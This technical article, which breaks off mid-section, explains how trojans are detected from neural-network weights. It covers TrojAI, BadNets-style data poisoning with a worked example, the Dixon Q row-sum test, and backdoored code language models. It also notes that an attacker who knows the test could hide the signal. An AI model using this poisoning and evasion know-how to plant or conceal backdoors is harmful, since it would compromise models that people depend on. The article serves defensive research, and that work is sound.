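# Detecting trojaned neural networks from weight statistics, spectra and topological features

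## What a weight-based trojan detector reads and how it is tested

A trojan, or backdoor, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Trojan detection is the attempt to determine whether a finished model contains a trojan. Some methods search for the trigger by running the model on many altered inputs. Most weight-based methods compute numbers from the model's stored parameters without running it, and look for values that are common in trojaned models and rare in clean ones. Researchers have designed many such numbers by hand, including averages of the last layer's weights, norms, singular values, sorted lists of weights, and topological summaries of how neurons connect. Much of the evidence about them comes from TrojAI, a programme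 of IARPA, the research-funding agency of the US intelligence services. IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019 and closed it with a final report in January 2026.

### How an attacker plants a trojan

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the attack for image classifiers in *BadNets* (2017). They trained a US traffic-sign detector that classified ordinary signs correctly but labeled a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note as a speed-limit sign. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%.

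They poisoned the training data, as in the following small example. The classifier is modelled on the first round of the TrojAI competition, documented in *image-classification-jun2020* by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which ran TrojAI's tests. It sorts synthetic traffic signs into five classes, and the trigger is a polygon of a single colour. Suppose the training set holds 1,000 images of each sign. The attacker copies 25 images from each of classes 1, 2, 4 and 5, pastes a red hexagon onto the sign in every copy, and labels all 100 copies class 3. About 9% of the images labelled class 3 are now poisoned. The attacker then trains the network normally. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on every image, including the 100 mislabelled ones, and the easiest way to fit those is to learn that a red hexagon means class 3. No clean image contains a red hexagon,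 so this rule causes no errors on clean images.

Class 3 is the target class, the one the trigger makes the model output. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. The hexagon is a universal trigger because it works on signs from every class. An attacker can also make a trigger that works only on chosen source classes, by adding training images of the other classes that carry the hexagon but keep their correct labels. TrojAI's test team used both kinds and put up to four triggers in one model.

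The customer usually specifies the network's architecture, so the attacker can only put the trigger recogniser in the values of the weights. Gu and his co-authors point out that adding a second network to recognise the trigger would be easier, but it would be obvious to the customer.

### What a buyer can check

Gu and colleagues describe a buyer who measures a model's accuracy on held-out data and accepts the model if its accuracy reaches a target. A trojaned model passes because the held-out data do not contain the trigger. Trying triggers at random is hopeless when the trigger could be any shape, colour, position or image filter. Retraining does not reliably remove the trojan either. When Gu and colleagues retrained their trojaned US sign classifier on Swedish signs, the new model still lost 25% in accuracy, on average, when the trigger was present.

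The buyer often cannot inspect the training data either. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, TrojAI's final report, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that the programme concentrated on finished models because organisations take models from vendors and public repositories with little or no view of how they were trained. One way to test such a model is trigger inversion, which uses the model's gradients to reconstruct a pattern that flips its answers. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew, but it takes heavy computation for each model examined. A weight test takes much less computation, because once the detector is built, checking a new model means computing some statistics and, in many designs, running a small classifier once. Some detectors also use a few clean inputs, and in the first round NIST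 supplied a folder of them with each model.

A weight test returns a probability that a network is trojaned but does not identify the trigger. A buyer who gets a score of 0.9 therefore has no trigger to show the vendor and no direct way to confirm the accusation.

### Two ways to build the detector

A layer of a neural network stores its weights as a matrix. Each row holds one neuron's input weights, and each row of the last layer corresponds to one output class. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, store their weights in four-dimensional arrays that a program can flatten into a matrix. A weight feature is any number that a fixed formula produces from these arrays, such as the largest weight in layer 7 or the sum of row 3 in the last layer.

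One design looks for an outlier inside a single model. Reese and colleagues describe a version from the University of California San Diego that adds up each row of the last layer's matrix, which gives one number per class, and checks for an outlier with Dixon's Q-test. The test divides the gap between the suspicious value and its nearest neighbour by the full range of values. If five classes have row sums of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 3.9, then Q is (3.9 − 1.4) / (3.9 − 1.1), or about 0.89, and the fifth class looks like a target class. If the largest sum were 1.5 instead, Q would be 0.25 and the class would not look suspicious. Because the method compares a model's classes with each other, the buyer in principle needs no other models. But the natural spread of row sums differs between architectures and datasets, and Reese and colleagues suggest using a collection of known clean and trojaned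 models to set the threshold.

The other design requires such a collection. The developer gathers a set of labelled models, computes the same features for each one, and trains an ordinary classifier (logistic regression, a random forest, gradient boosting) to predict the label from the features. Hand-made features matter so much here because each neural network is only one data point for this classifier. An image classifier can have tens of millions of weights, while the labelled set has perhaps a thousand models, so a classifier trained on the raw weights could easily find some combination that separates the labelled models by chance.

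An outlier test relies on a guess about how a trojan changes a network. A trained classifier can pick up patterns that nobody predicted, including patterns spread over many layers. But it depends far more on where its examples came from, because it can learn any difference between the clean and trojaned models it was trained on, even one the trojans didn't cause.

### TrojAI's models, hidden tests and leaderboard

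The central task of TrojAI's test team was to build the sets of clean and trojaned models. IARPA's *TrojAI* page lists NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratory as test partners, and ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International as the leading contractors for detection. Reese and colleagues report that by the end of the program the test team had released or sequestered 19,264 models, roughly half of them trojaned. The models ranged from malware classifiers with a few small layers to language models with nine billion parameters.

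The programme ran in rounds, each with its own task, architectures and triggers. For most rounds the test team split the models into a training set, a test set and a holdout set. It published the training set with labels and kept the other two hidden. Teams submitted their detectors as packaged software, and NIST ran them against the test set on a machine with no network access and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. A team could submit about every twelve hours, often enough to tune a detector to the test set by trial and error. NIST used the holdout set to catch such tuning.

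The first round had 1,000 training models and 100 test models. Later rounds had far fewer, and a language-model round in 2024 had only twelve training models. In some cases the test team published just one clean model and one trojaned one, to push teams towards detectors that need little calibration. This puts any method that has to learn from a large labelled set at a disadvantage.

The labels record how the test team made each model, and they can be wrong. NIST later found that a bug in the first round's trigger code had left six models labeled "poisoned" with no trigger in their training data. Two of them were in the 100-model test set, where a perfect detector would have been marked wrong for calling them clean. A badly trained network that keeps confusing two signs can also look trojaned from the outside, and the test team tried to limit this by making its models as accurate as it could.

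### Cross-entropy and AUC

For each model a detector returns a probability p that the model is trojaned. TrojAI at first ranked detectors by cross-entropy loss, which for N models is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

where y is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one. Lower is better. For each model the formula takes the probability that the detector gave to the true answer and charges its negative logarithm, so a confident error is very expensive. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores ln 2, about 0.69.

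AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The two measures can disagree badly, as two invented detectors show on the same five models.

| Model | Truth | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | trojaned | 0.90 | 0.99 |
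| B | trojaned | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| C | clean | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| D | clean | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| E | clean | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| **Cross-entropy** | | 0.43 | 1.95 |
| **AUC** | | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Two trojaned and three clean models make six pairs of one trojaned and one clean model. Detector 1 orders five of them correctly but ranks the clean model C above the trojaned model B, so its AUC is 5/6. Its cross-entropy is the average of five penalties, the largest of which, 1.20, comes from giving C a 0.70 probability of being trojaned. Detector 2 orders all six pairs correctly, but its cross-entropy is nearly three times that of always answering 0.5, because it gives all three clean models a probability close to 1 of being trojaned.

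The first round's pass mark was a cross-entropy below 0.3465, half the score of a detector that always answers 0.5. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that the leading team's detector reached 0.22 on the holdout set, with an AUC of 0.97. But Reese and colleagues found that many early detectors classified models correctly at a threshold of 0.5 and still scored poorly, because their probabilities were badly calibrated. Teams then worked hard on calibration and also learned to clip their probabilities. A detector that gives a clean model a trojan probability of 1.0 has an infinite loss, while capping the probability at 0.95 limits the loss on that model to 3.0. Neither calibration nor clipping makes a detector better at finding trojans, and the programme eventually made AUC its main score.

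That was a reasonable choice for comparing methods, but AUC doesn't measure how well a detector works at a particular cut-off. A buyer with one model to check has nothing to rank it against and must pick a cut-off. At 0.5, Detector 2 would reject every model in the table. AUC is also noisy on small test sets. With six trojaned and six clean models there are 36 pairs, so each wrongly ordered pair lowers the AUC by almost 0.03.

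### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Two networks can have different weights and compute exactly the same function. A trojan is a behaviour, but a feature that differs between two such networks does not depend on behaviour alone.

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves every output unchanged. This permutation symmetry holds for any activation function, and *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) attributes the observation to Sussmann (1992). Neurons that use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have a further symmetry because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) for any positive α. Multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by α and dividing its output weights by α therefore leaves the network's function unchanged (*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, 2026), and α can differ for each neuron.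 *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that this fails for activations such as sigmoid and tanh, whose outputs don't scale in proportion to their inputs.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU neurons, no biases and one output:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1+4x_2) + 1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(8x_1-6x_2)$$

The hidden layer's matrix has rows (3, 4) and (8, −6). Its singular values measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions. Because the rows are at right angles, the singular values equal their lengths, 5 and 10. The table compares this network with a version with the two neurons swapped and a version with the first neuron rescaled by α = 2.

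| | Original | Neurons swapped | First neuron rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-layer rows | (3, 4), (8, −6) | (8, −6), (3, 4) | (6, 8), (8, −6) |
| Output weights | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Output for input (1, 1) | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Hidden weights, sorted | −6, 3, 4, 8 | −6, 3, 4, 8 | −6, 6, 8, 8 |
| Singular values | 10, 5 | 10, 5 | 10, 10 |

The outputs agree for every input, not only (1, 1). The swap leaves the sorted list and the singular values unchanged, but the rescaling changes both. Dividing by the overall size of the matrix would not fix this, because the ratio of the two singular values has also changed, from 2 to 1.

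Because of permutation symmetry, "the weight in row 40, column 12" is not a meaningful feature to compare between two networks that started from different random weights. Neuron 40 in one has no particular relation to neuron 40 in the other, although the neurons may still line up if both networks grew out of the same pre-trained model. Minimum, maximum, mean and norm avoid the problem because they ignore order, and Reese and colleagues list such quantities under "invariant weight statistics". However, they are invariant only to order. Rescaling changes all of them, as well as the last layer's row sums. For example, if two classes have rows (3, 0) and (0, 2), the first has the larger sum. Rescaling the first neuron of the layer below by α = 3 changes the rows to (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the second class now has the larger sum, even though the network's predictions are unchanged.

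An attacker could use this freedom to shift any scale-dependent feature while leaving the trojan intact. Such features can still carry information, because honest training does not pick scales at random. One influence on scale is weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights. In the example, the squares of the first neuron's input weights and output weight add up to 25 + 4 = 29. Rescaling can bring the total down to 20, with the input and output sides contributing 10 each, and weight decay pulls the neuron towards that balance. The starting weights, the learning rate and the length of training also affect scale, so a norm or a singular value depends partly on what the network does and partly on how it was trained.

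### Generation artifacts

A detector trained on a labelled model set can succeed by picking up generation artifacts, which are differences between clean and trojaned test models that come from how the models were produced and not from the trojan.

Suppose a test team trains its clean models for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and its trojaned models for 15, because with fewer the attack success rate stays too low. Suppose also that weights in this architecture keep growing during training, so that a certain layer's norm is close to 20 after 10 epochs and close to 23 after 15. A detector that computes only this norm and flags models above 21.5 will separate the two groups perfectly. Its AUC will be 1.0 on the published models, the hidden test set and the holdout, since the team made all three in the same way. But if a buyer uses it on models from elsewhere, it will flag a clean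 model whose vendor trained it for 15 epochs and miss a trojaned model whose attacker needed only 10.

Hidden test sets guard against a detector that has memorised its training models, but not against one that relies on a difference in training length between clean and trojaned models. NIST's *Results* page, part of the leaderboard's documentation, warns that scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not indicate a detector's general quality. A better check is to train clean models for 15 epochs, like the trojaned ones, and measure the AUC again. In the example, it would drop to about 0.5.

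Besides training length, the two groups might differ in their starting pre-trained models or learning rates. Selection can also create a difference. If the test team discards models that miss an accuracy target, and trojaned models miss it more often, the trojaned models that remain will be an unusual sample. An outlier test that compares classes within one model is less affected, because five extra epochs should change all the classes in roughly the same way. However, if its threshold is set on a labelled model set, that threshold can still depend on these differences between the groups.

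The trojaned models in the hypothetical needed the extra epochs because they learned the trojan slowly, so the trojan indirectly caused their larger norm. A larger norm would be a usable warning sign if real attackers faced the same delay and honest vendors all stopped at 10 epochs, but the buyer has no reason to expect either.

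## An unusually high average weight for the target class in the final layer

Fields, Samragh and colleagues at the University of California San Diego introduced the row-sum test in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021). They proposed that in the last layer of a trojaned image classifier, the row of weights for the target class has a higher average than the other rows. Checking a network with ten classes takes ten averages and one division, and the buyer doesn't need images or a trigger search.

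### Why poisoned training raises the target row

By the time an image reaches the last layer, the network has turned it into a list of numbers, its features, written z. The last layer multiplies z by row W_i to get a score for class i, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities ŷ_i that add up to 1. With cross-entropy as the training loss, one image changes each row as follows:

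$$W_i \leftarrow W_i + \eta\,(y_i-\hat{y}_i)\,z$$

Here η is the learning rate, and y_i is 1 for the class on the image's label and 0 for every other class. The bracket is positive for the labelled class and negative for the rest. Fields and colleagues assume that z is the output of a ReLU, so none of its entries is negative. Each image therefore pushes the weights in its own label's row up and those in all the other rows down.

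In clean training, only images of class 3 raise the weights in the row for class 3, by adding positive multiples of their features. If an attacker adds images of classes 1, 2, 4 and 5 that carry a trigger and labels them class 3, those images raise row 3 too. Row 3 is then the only row to which images from every class add positive multiples of their features.

For any image, the labels add up to 1 and so do the probabilities, so the bracketed differences add up to zero. The other rows together therefore lose as much as the labelled row gains. A trojan that raises the target row thus tends to lower the others, which widens the gap.

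The traffic-sign example from the previous section shows the size of the effect at the start of training. Its training set has 1,000 clean images of each of five signs, plus 100 images with a red hexagon, labeled 3. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.2. If every image has the same average feature value, the change in a row's average is proportional to the sum of its brackets over all the images.

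| Images | Row 3 (target) | Each other row |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, of the row's own class | 1,000 × 0.8 = 800 | 1,000 × 0.8 = 800 |
| Clean, of the other four classes | 4,000 × (−0.2) = −800 | 4,000 × (−0.2) = −800 |
| With hexagon, labelled 3 | 100 × 0.8 = 80 | 100 × (−0.2) = −20 |
| **Total** | **+80** | **−20** |

However, 100 extra correctly labelled images of sign 3 would give exactly the same totals, because only the labels matter at this stage. The effects differ later. The network soon recognises an ordinary sign 3, so the bracket for that image shrinks towards zero and the image has little further effect on the weights. A picture of sign 1 with a hexagon takes longer to learn. If the network scores sign 1 eight points higher for class 1 than for class 3, the hexagon has to shift that difference by more than eight points. Until it does, the image keeps raising row 3 and lowering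 row 1.

The derivation leaves out an opposing effect. Clean images of sign 1 are still labeled 1, so whenever the network gives them some probability of class 3, training on them lowers row 3's weights along the same features where their poisoned copies raised them. This doesn't cancel the trigger's own contribution, which is the difference between an image's features with the trigger and without it. The gradient therefore explains why the target row might end up higher, but how much higher, and whether the rise is still there when training ends, have to be measured.

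### What the argument depends on

The method needs a universal trigger. Suppose the hexagon turns only sign 1 into class 3, while signs 2, 4 and 5 keep their correct labels even with it. Row 3 then picks up features from only one other class, and signs 2, 4 and 5 lower its weights whenever they appear with the hexagon. Reese and colleagues therefore describe the San Diego method as one for universal trojans, and they report no scores for it.

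The argument also requires non-negative features. If z = (1, −2, −1), which has an average of about −0.67, adding 0.1z to a row lowers the row's average by 0.067, so a poisoned image can lower the target row's average. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, found non-negative features in common ReLU-based networks such as VGG, GoogleNet and ResNet, but normalisation layers give other architectures features of both signs. The argument can't be used to predict the row average in those networks.

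Cross-entropy with softmax fixes the signs of the brackets and makes them add up to zero. A squared-error loss on the raw scores does neither, and the signs can change because it lowers the labelled row whenever the score overshoots its target. An attacker who edits the finished weights directly isn't bound by the gradient.

Finally, the features of the original image have to remain after the trigger is added. A small patch leaves most of the sign visible, so a poisoned picture of sign 1 still has most of the features of sign 1. If a trigger hid most of the image, all the poisoned pictures would have nearly the same features, and row 3 would only have to learn one more pattern, as it would for a class that contained two designs of sign. Its average weight might still rise, but not because it had learned features from the other classes. An Instagram filter is an intermediate case, because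 it recolours every pixel but leaves the shapes in place.

Even when all of this holds, the test measures only each row's final average weight, not how much that average changed during training. Rows start with different averages, and rescaling the ReLU neurons below them can change these averages without changing the network's predictions.

### Dixon's Q for eight classes

Fields and colleagues apply Dixon's Q-test to the row averages:

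$$Q = \frac{\text{largest} - \text{second largest}}{\text{largest} - \text{smallest}}$$

Averages and sums give the same Q, because dividing every row sum by the number of features divides both the numerator and the denominator of Q by that number. For eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence.

In a hypothetical network with eight classes, seven have row averages, in thousandths, of −21, −18, −16, −15, −13, −12 and −10. The table shows Q for several values of the eighth average.

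| Network | Class 8 | Gap at the top | Range | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −6 | 4 | 15 | 0.27 |
| Trojaned, target class 8 | 12 | 22 | 33 | 0.67 |
| Trojaned, but class 8 started at −30 | −12 | 2 | 11 | 0.18 |
| Two trojans, which also raise class 7 to 11 | 12 | 1 | 33 | 0.03 |

The test flags the second network but not the first. It does not flag the third either, although the trojan raised class 8's average weight by 0.018, the same amount as in the second. That average started so low that the increase only brought it among the averages of the other classes. In the last network, the test misses both target classes because neither stands out as a lone outlier. Dixon designed the test for a single outlier, but TrojAI's test team sometimes put several triggers in one model.

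The cut-off depends on the number of classes, since a large gap at the top is less surprising when there are few values. In the standard tables, the 90% cut-off is 0.642 for five values and 0.412 for ten. The tables also assume that ordinary values are normally distributed, which may not be true for the rows of a neural network. This is one reason to set the threshold using known models instead, as Fields and colleagues did in most of their tests.

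### Results on TrojAI models

The main test used 174 trojaned and 502 clean models from TrojAI's second round. The models came from seven architecture families, including ResNet, DenseNet and VGG, and classified synthetic traffic signs. A single-coloured polygon on the sign triggered some trojans, and an Instagram filter over the whole image triggered others.

For polygon triggers, a threshold of Q = 0.38 missed 2% of the trojaned models and raised false alarms on 3.8% of the clean ones. Filter triggers were harder to detect. The next table compares the two types at similar false-alarm rates, using error rates from Fields and colleagues.

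| False alarms on clean models | Polygon trojans missed | Filter trojans missed |
|---|---|---|
| about 9% | 1.0% | 16.3% |
| about 4% | 2% | 19.7% |

With polygon triggers, the test can reduce false alarms to 1% of clean models if the buyer accepts missing 8% of the trojans. With filter triggers, reducing misses to 4.7% raises false alarms to 44.6% of clean models, which makes the test close to useless.

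The paper's figures for filter trojans contradict each other. In the text, Fields and colleagues write that a threshold of 0.3 misses only 2% of them at a 9% false-alarm rate, but their table lists 16.3% missed at that same rate. The polygon results support the false-alarm rate, showing 8.6% at almost the same threshold, 0.297. The table is more believable, because its four entries form a consistent sequence and the text itself describes a larger number of filter-trojaned models with low Q.

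In their headline TrojAI result, Fields and colleagues report detecting 98% of trojaned networks with under 4% false positives, on more than 650 diverse models, but those rates are for polygon triggers only. If the 174 trojaned models were split evenly between the two trigger types, the table implies that a threshold with 4% false positives missed about 11% of them. A buyer doesn't know which type of trigger to expect, so they can't use a threshold of 0.38 for one and 0.3 for the other.

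Fields and colleagues also chose these thresholds on the same labelled models they then scored. This probably inflated the results very little, because they tuned only one number on 676 models. The bigger risk is that a threshold chosen on these models doesn't suit others. Round 2 models have between 5 and 25 classes, and a Q of 0.38 is unremarkable with five classes but quite surprising with 25, so the same threshold would produce different error rates on a different mix of class counts.

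False alarms also matter more in practice than in a test set where a quarter of the models are trojaned. In a repository of 1,000 models with ten trojans, a detector that catches 89% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 4% of clean ones would flag about nine trojaned models and 40 clean ones.

### The models that the test left out

Fields and colleagues used 174 trojaned models, which is suspiciously few. According to NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* (2020), the documentation for Round 2, the published training set has 1,104 models, half of them poisoned. They therefore used fewer than a third of the 552 trojaned models in the set.

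Fields and colleagues don't explain the selection, but they almost certainly left out the models with source-specific triggers, because their threat model covers only triggers that work on inputs from every class. According to the documentation, NIST set triggers to attack one class, two classes, or all of them. If the test team used these settings equally often, about 184 of the 552 trojaned models would have universal triggers. Counts from other researchers fit this estimate. *EX-RAY* (2021) counts 276 Round 2 models with polygon triggers, and *BEAGLE* (2023) tested detectors on 92 with universal polygon triggers, exactly a third of the 276.

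The clean models also have a gap, with 502 instead of 552. Fields and colleagues do not list SqueezeNet among their architectures, and it has no ordinary linear last layer to test because it classifies with a convolution. Two of the 22 architectures in Round 2 are versions of SqueezeNet. If the clean models were split evenly across architectures, about 50 of the 552 would be SqueezeNets, which matches the gap.

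Leaving out SqueezeNet is harmless because a buyer can see a model's architecture, but the buyer can't see the trigger, so leaving out source-specific triggers is a more serious limitation. The derivation predicts a weaker signal for these trojans, and the results don't include a measurement of it. If there were no signal, a detector that caught every model with a universal trigger would still catch only 174 of the 552 trojaned models in the round, or 32%.

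### Poisoning rate and class size

Fields and colleagues found that Q tends to rise with the share of poisoned training data, with a correlation of 0.27 for polygon models and 0.51 for filter models. They argue that an attacker therefore has to choose between a reliable trigger and a hidden one. The correlations support a much weaker claim, since squaring them shows that the poisoning rate accounts for about 7% of the variation in Q among polygon models and 26% among filter models. Fields and colleagues also didn't plot Q against the attack success rate, which is what the attacker cares about.

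The range of poisoning rates also needs correcting. Fields and colleagues describe attacks that poison between 2% and 50% of the training data, but NIST defines the rate as a percentage of the images in the target class, from 1% to 50%. With ten equally large classes, poisoning half of one class means poisoning 5% of all the images.

For a more controlled test, Fields and colleagues trained 20 clean and 40 trojaned networks of one architecture on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. They varied the target class, placed triggers of 2 × 2 to 12 × 12 pixels in different corners, and poisoned 10% to 50% of the data. Q separated the two groups without error. This test was easier than Round 2 because it used a single architecture and heavy poisoning, but it shows that the signal also appears in models that NIST didn't make.

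In the worked example, 100 clean images had the same effect on row 3 as 100 poisoned ones. Poisoning usually enlarges the target class, so the outlier might only reflect class size. GTSRB also helps with this problem because its classes are already very uneven, from 210 training images for class 0 to 2,250 for class 3. Fields and colleagues trained one trojaned model with each of these classes as the target, and the target row stood out both times. Two clean models trained on the same uneven data had no notable outlier.

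They concluded that the signature does not depend on how the training data are distributed. Four models are weak evidence for that, but the two clean models rule out the simplest alternative, that any large class produces an outlier. A stricter control, which they don't report, would be a clean model whose training set has as many extra unpoisoned images in one class as an attacker would add poisoned ones.

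### Trojans added to finished networks

The trojans discussed so far were all inserted by training on poisoned data from the start. TrojanNN, a 2017 attack, instead starts with a network that is already trained. The attacker picks internal neurons that strongly affect the output, computes a trigger that activates them, and retrains only part of the network. Fields and colleagues tested models published by the attack's creators.

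Two face-recognition networks with about 2,000 classes, one with a square trigger and one with a watermark, had a clear outlier at the target class, as did two speech-recognition networks. In the speech networks, the average of the target row rose and the averages of all the other rows fell, as the zero-sum rule predicts. The rise was almost twice as large when the attacker used neurons in the first fully connected layer as when the attacker used neurons in the fourth convolutional layer. Retraining leaves everything before the chosen neurons frozen, so attacking a later layer preserves more of the original image's features, which the derivation depends on.

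The test missed the fifth trojaned model, which estimates people's ages. The average weight in its target row had also risen and the averages in the other rows had fallen, but the rise was small, and the target row's average had been abnormally low in the clean version of the network. Fields and colleagues could see the change only because they had the clean version for comparison. A buyer with only the trojaned network would have judged it clean. They also claim in their introduction 100% detection on the datasets that trojan researchers commonly use, which is hard to reconcile with this miss.

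None of these attackers knew about the test, and one who did could train the network to hide the outlier, with some loss of accuracy.

### Language models of code

Three years later, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for the same signal in models that read source code. They used nine pre-trained models, including CodeBERT, PLBART and several sizes of CodeT5, fine-tuned for two tasks, deciding whether a piece of C or C++ code is vulnerable and deciding whether two pieces of Java code do the same thing. The triggers were lines of dead code, which never affect what a program does, or renamed variables. Poisoned examples made up 2% to 5% of the training data.

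Hussain and colleagues plotted the distribution of the last layer's weights for each of 27 trojaned models, with one curve per class. In trojaned image models, the target class's curve had shifted to the right. They saw no such shift in these 27 models, even though most of the trojans worked well. On the clone-detection task, the attack success rate was above 97% for every model.

Hussain and colleagues suggest that the code models are larger, so the trojan can spread over more weights, and that triggers made of code are subtler than image filters. One of their experiments counts against the first explanation. They froze the pre-trained weights and trained only the classifier, so the trojan could only be in the classifier's weights. Four of these models for the vulnerability task had attack success rates above 60% with renamed variables, but still showed no major shift.

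The study's design may also explain the result. With two classes, there is only one foreign class to collect features from. Dixon's Q is also meaningless for two averages, because the gap between them is the whole range and Q always equals 1. Hussain and colleagues therefore judged the plots by eye, which can miss a real difference. Suppose a row has 768 weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a trojan raises every weight by 0.003. The curve moves by only 0.15 standard deviations, which is hard to see, but the shift is about four times the standard error of the row's average.

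These code models probably also lack the non-negative features that the derivation assumes, since transformer language models usually pass values of both signs to their last layer. If so, the derivation does not predict a rise for them. Hussain and colleagues showed that the visible shift found in image models does not appear in these code models, but they did not test whether a numerical comparison with clean models would find a smaller shift. The survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) describes a related, broader comparison of clean and poisoned versions of CodeBERT, which also found no significant differences in the attention weights and biases.

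### Later work on image classifiers

For image models, the later evidence is more mixed than negative. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024), which shares three authors with the 2021 paper, also examines the last layer. In neural collapse, the rows of the last layer become equally long and evenly spread in direction as training continues after the network has stopped making errors on its training data. The paper found that poisoning disturbs this symmetry. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the spread in row lengths relative to their mean was 0.009 for the clean model, 0.017 with 1% of the data poisoned and 0.053 with 5%.

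In the group's experiments on CIFAR-10, the ten-class version, the target row was consistently shorter than the others. This is compatible with the 2021 result, because a row can have a high average and still be short. For example, the row (3, −3, 1, −1) has an average of 0 and a length of about 4.5, while (1, 1, 1, 1) has an average of 1 and a length of 2. Two of the three trojaned models that Fields and colleagues plotted in 2021 had changed in this way, with weight moving from negative values to small positive ones. A detector that searched for an unusually long target row would miss such models.

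Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, examined the last layer under a wider range of attacks and concluded that the average-weight test isn't robust across architectures, datasets and attack types. Let z again stand for a clean image's features, δ for what the trigger adds to them, and b for the biases, which are constants that the last layer adds to each class's score. In their analysis, a trojan with target class t works if, for every other class j,

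$$(W_t-W_j)\cdot z + (W_t-W_j)\cdot\delta + (b_t-b_j)$$

exceeds some safety margin. A network can achieve this with larger weights in row t. It can also adjust only the few weights that respond to δ, or raise the bias b_t, which the 2021 test ignores. Training pushes the bias in the same direction as the weights, since its update is the same formula without z.

Yu and colleagues found examples of all these on CIFAR-10. In several trojaned models, the target row's weights were clearly raised. In a ResNet18 with a blended trigger, which mixes a second image into the picture, the middle of the target row's distribution looked ordinary, but the target class had the largest bias. In two models with nearly invisible triggers, the target row had a longer and thicker tail of negative weights, which pulls the average down, contrary to the 2021 prediction.

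Their own detector, DFBScanner, combines several measures of the last layer's weights and biases and compares the result with what is normal for clean models. They report that it caught 97.17% of more than 5,000 trojaned models with 20 kinds of trigger, with a false alarm rate of 0.95%. This suggests that the last layer holds usable evidence of many image trojans, although the row average alone doesn't capture it. However, the same group built both the detector and the benchmark, and nobody has yet shown that the chosen measures work on models from another source.

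HTell, a head-probing detector from the same group, doesn't require choosing measures. Yu and colleagues feed random feature vectors directly into the network's final block and check whether one class responds unusually strongly. They report that HTell caught 99.03% of more than 6,000 trojaned models and falsely flagged 2.11% of over 700 clean ones.

For ReLU networks, HTell resembles the 2021 San Diego test. It draws each random feature uniformly between 0 and 1, so the average feature is 0.5. If the final block is a single linear layer, the average score of class i is then half the sum of row i, plus the bias for that class. The San Diego test used the row sum but left out the bias. For networks with signed features, HTell draws its random values from a normal distribution centred on zero, so the positive and negative draws cancel and the average score is just the bias. Any further signal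 has to come from how the scores vary between probes, which depends on the lengths and directions of the rows.

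## Channels with unusually large norms

The average-weight test examines only the last layer, but Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, looked for traces of a trojan in every convolutional layer. Each filter in such a layer produces one output map, or channel. Their method, Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP), finds the channels whose weights could amplify a change in the input unusually strongly and sets those weights to zero. They built CLP to repair networks, not to detect trojans, but the same outliers could in principle be a warning sign.

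### Why a trigger might need amplifying

A 3 × 3 trigger patch covers less than 1% of a 32 × 32 image, yet it changes the network's prediction. Suppose the target class's score has to rise by 10 relative to the correct class's score. If the trigger moves the image by a distance of 0.5 (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), the network has to amplify that change 20 times, whereas a distance of 10 needs no amplification.

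The argument is therefore strongest for faint triggers, and triggers vary widely in how faint they are. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured this distance for ten attacks. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.53 for BppAttack, which slightly coarsens the colours, 2.84 for a BadNets patch and 9.98 for Narcissus, which overlays an optimised pattern on the whole image. Even a faint trigger doesn't need one very sensitive channel, because a network can spread the amplification across many channels and layers.

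### Three norms of one matrix

A norm measures the size of a vector or matrix. Take a layer with two inputs and two neurons:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$$

| Norm | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of row 2 | √(4² + 5²) = 6.40 | The most that neuron 2's output can change when the input moves by 1 |
| Frobenius norm of A | √(3² + 0² + 4² + 5²) = 7.07 | The overall size of the weights |
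| Spectral norm of A | √45 = 6.71 | The most that the two outputs together can change when the input moves by 1 |

The spectral norm of the layer's weight matrix A is its largest singular value, the most that A can stretch any input relative to its length. A maps the input (1, 1), of length 1.41, to (3, 9), of length 9.49, which stretches it by a factor of 6.71. A stretches no other direction more, so its spectral norm is 6.71. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm.

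### The bound for each channel

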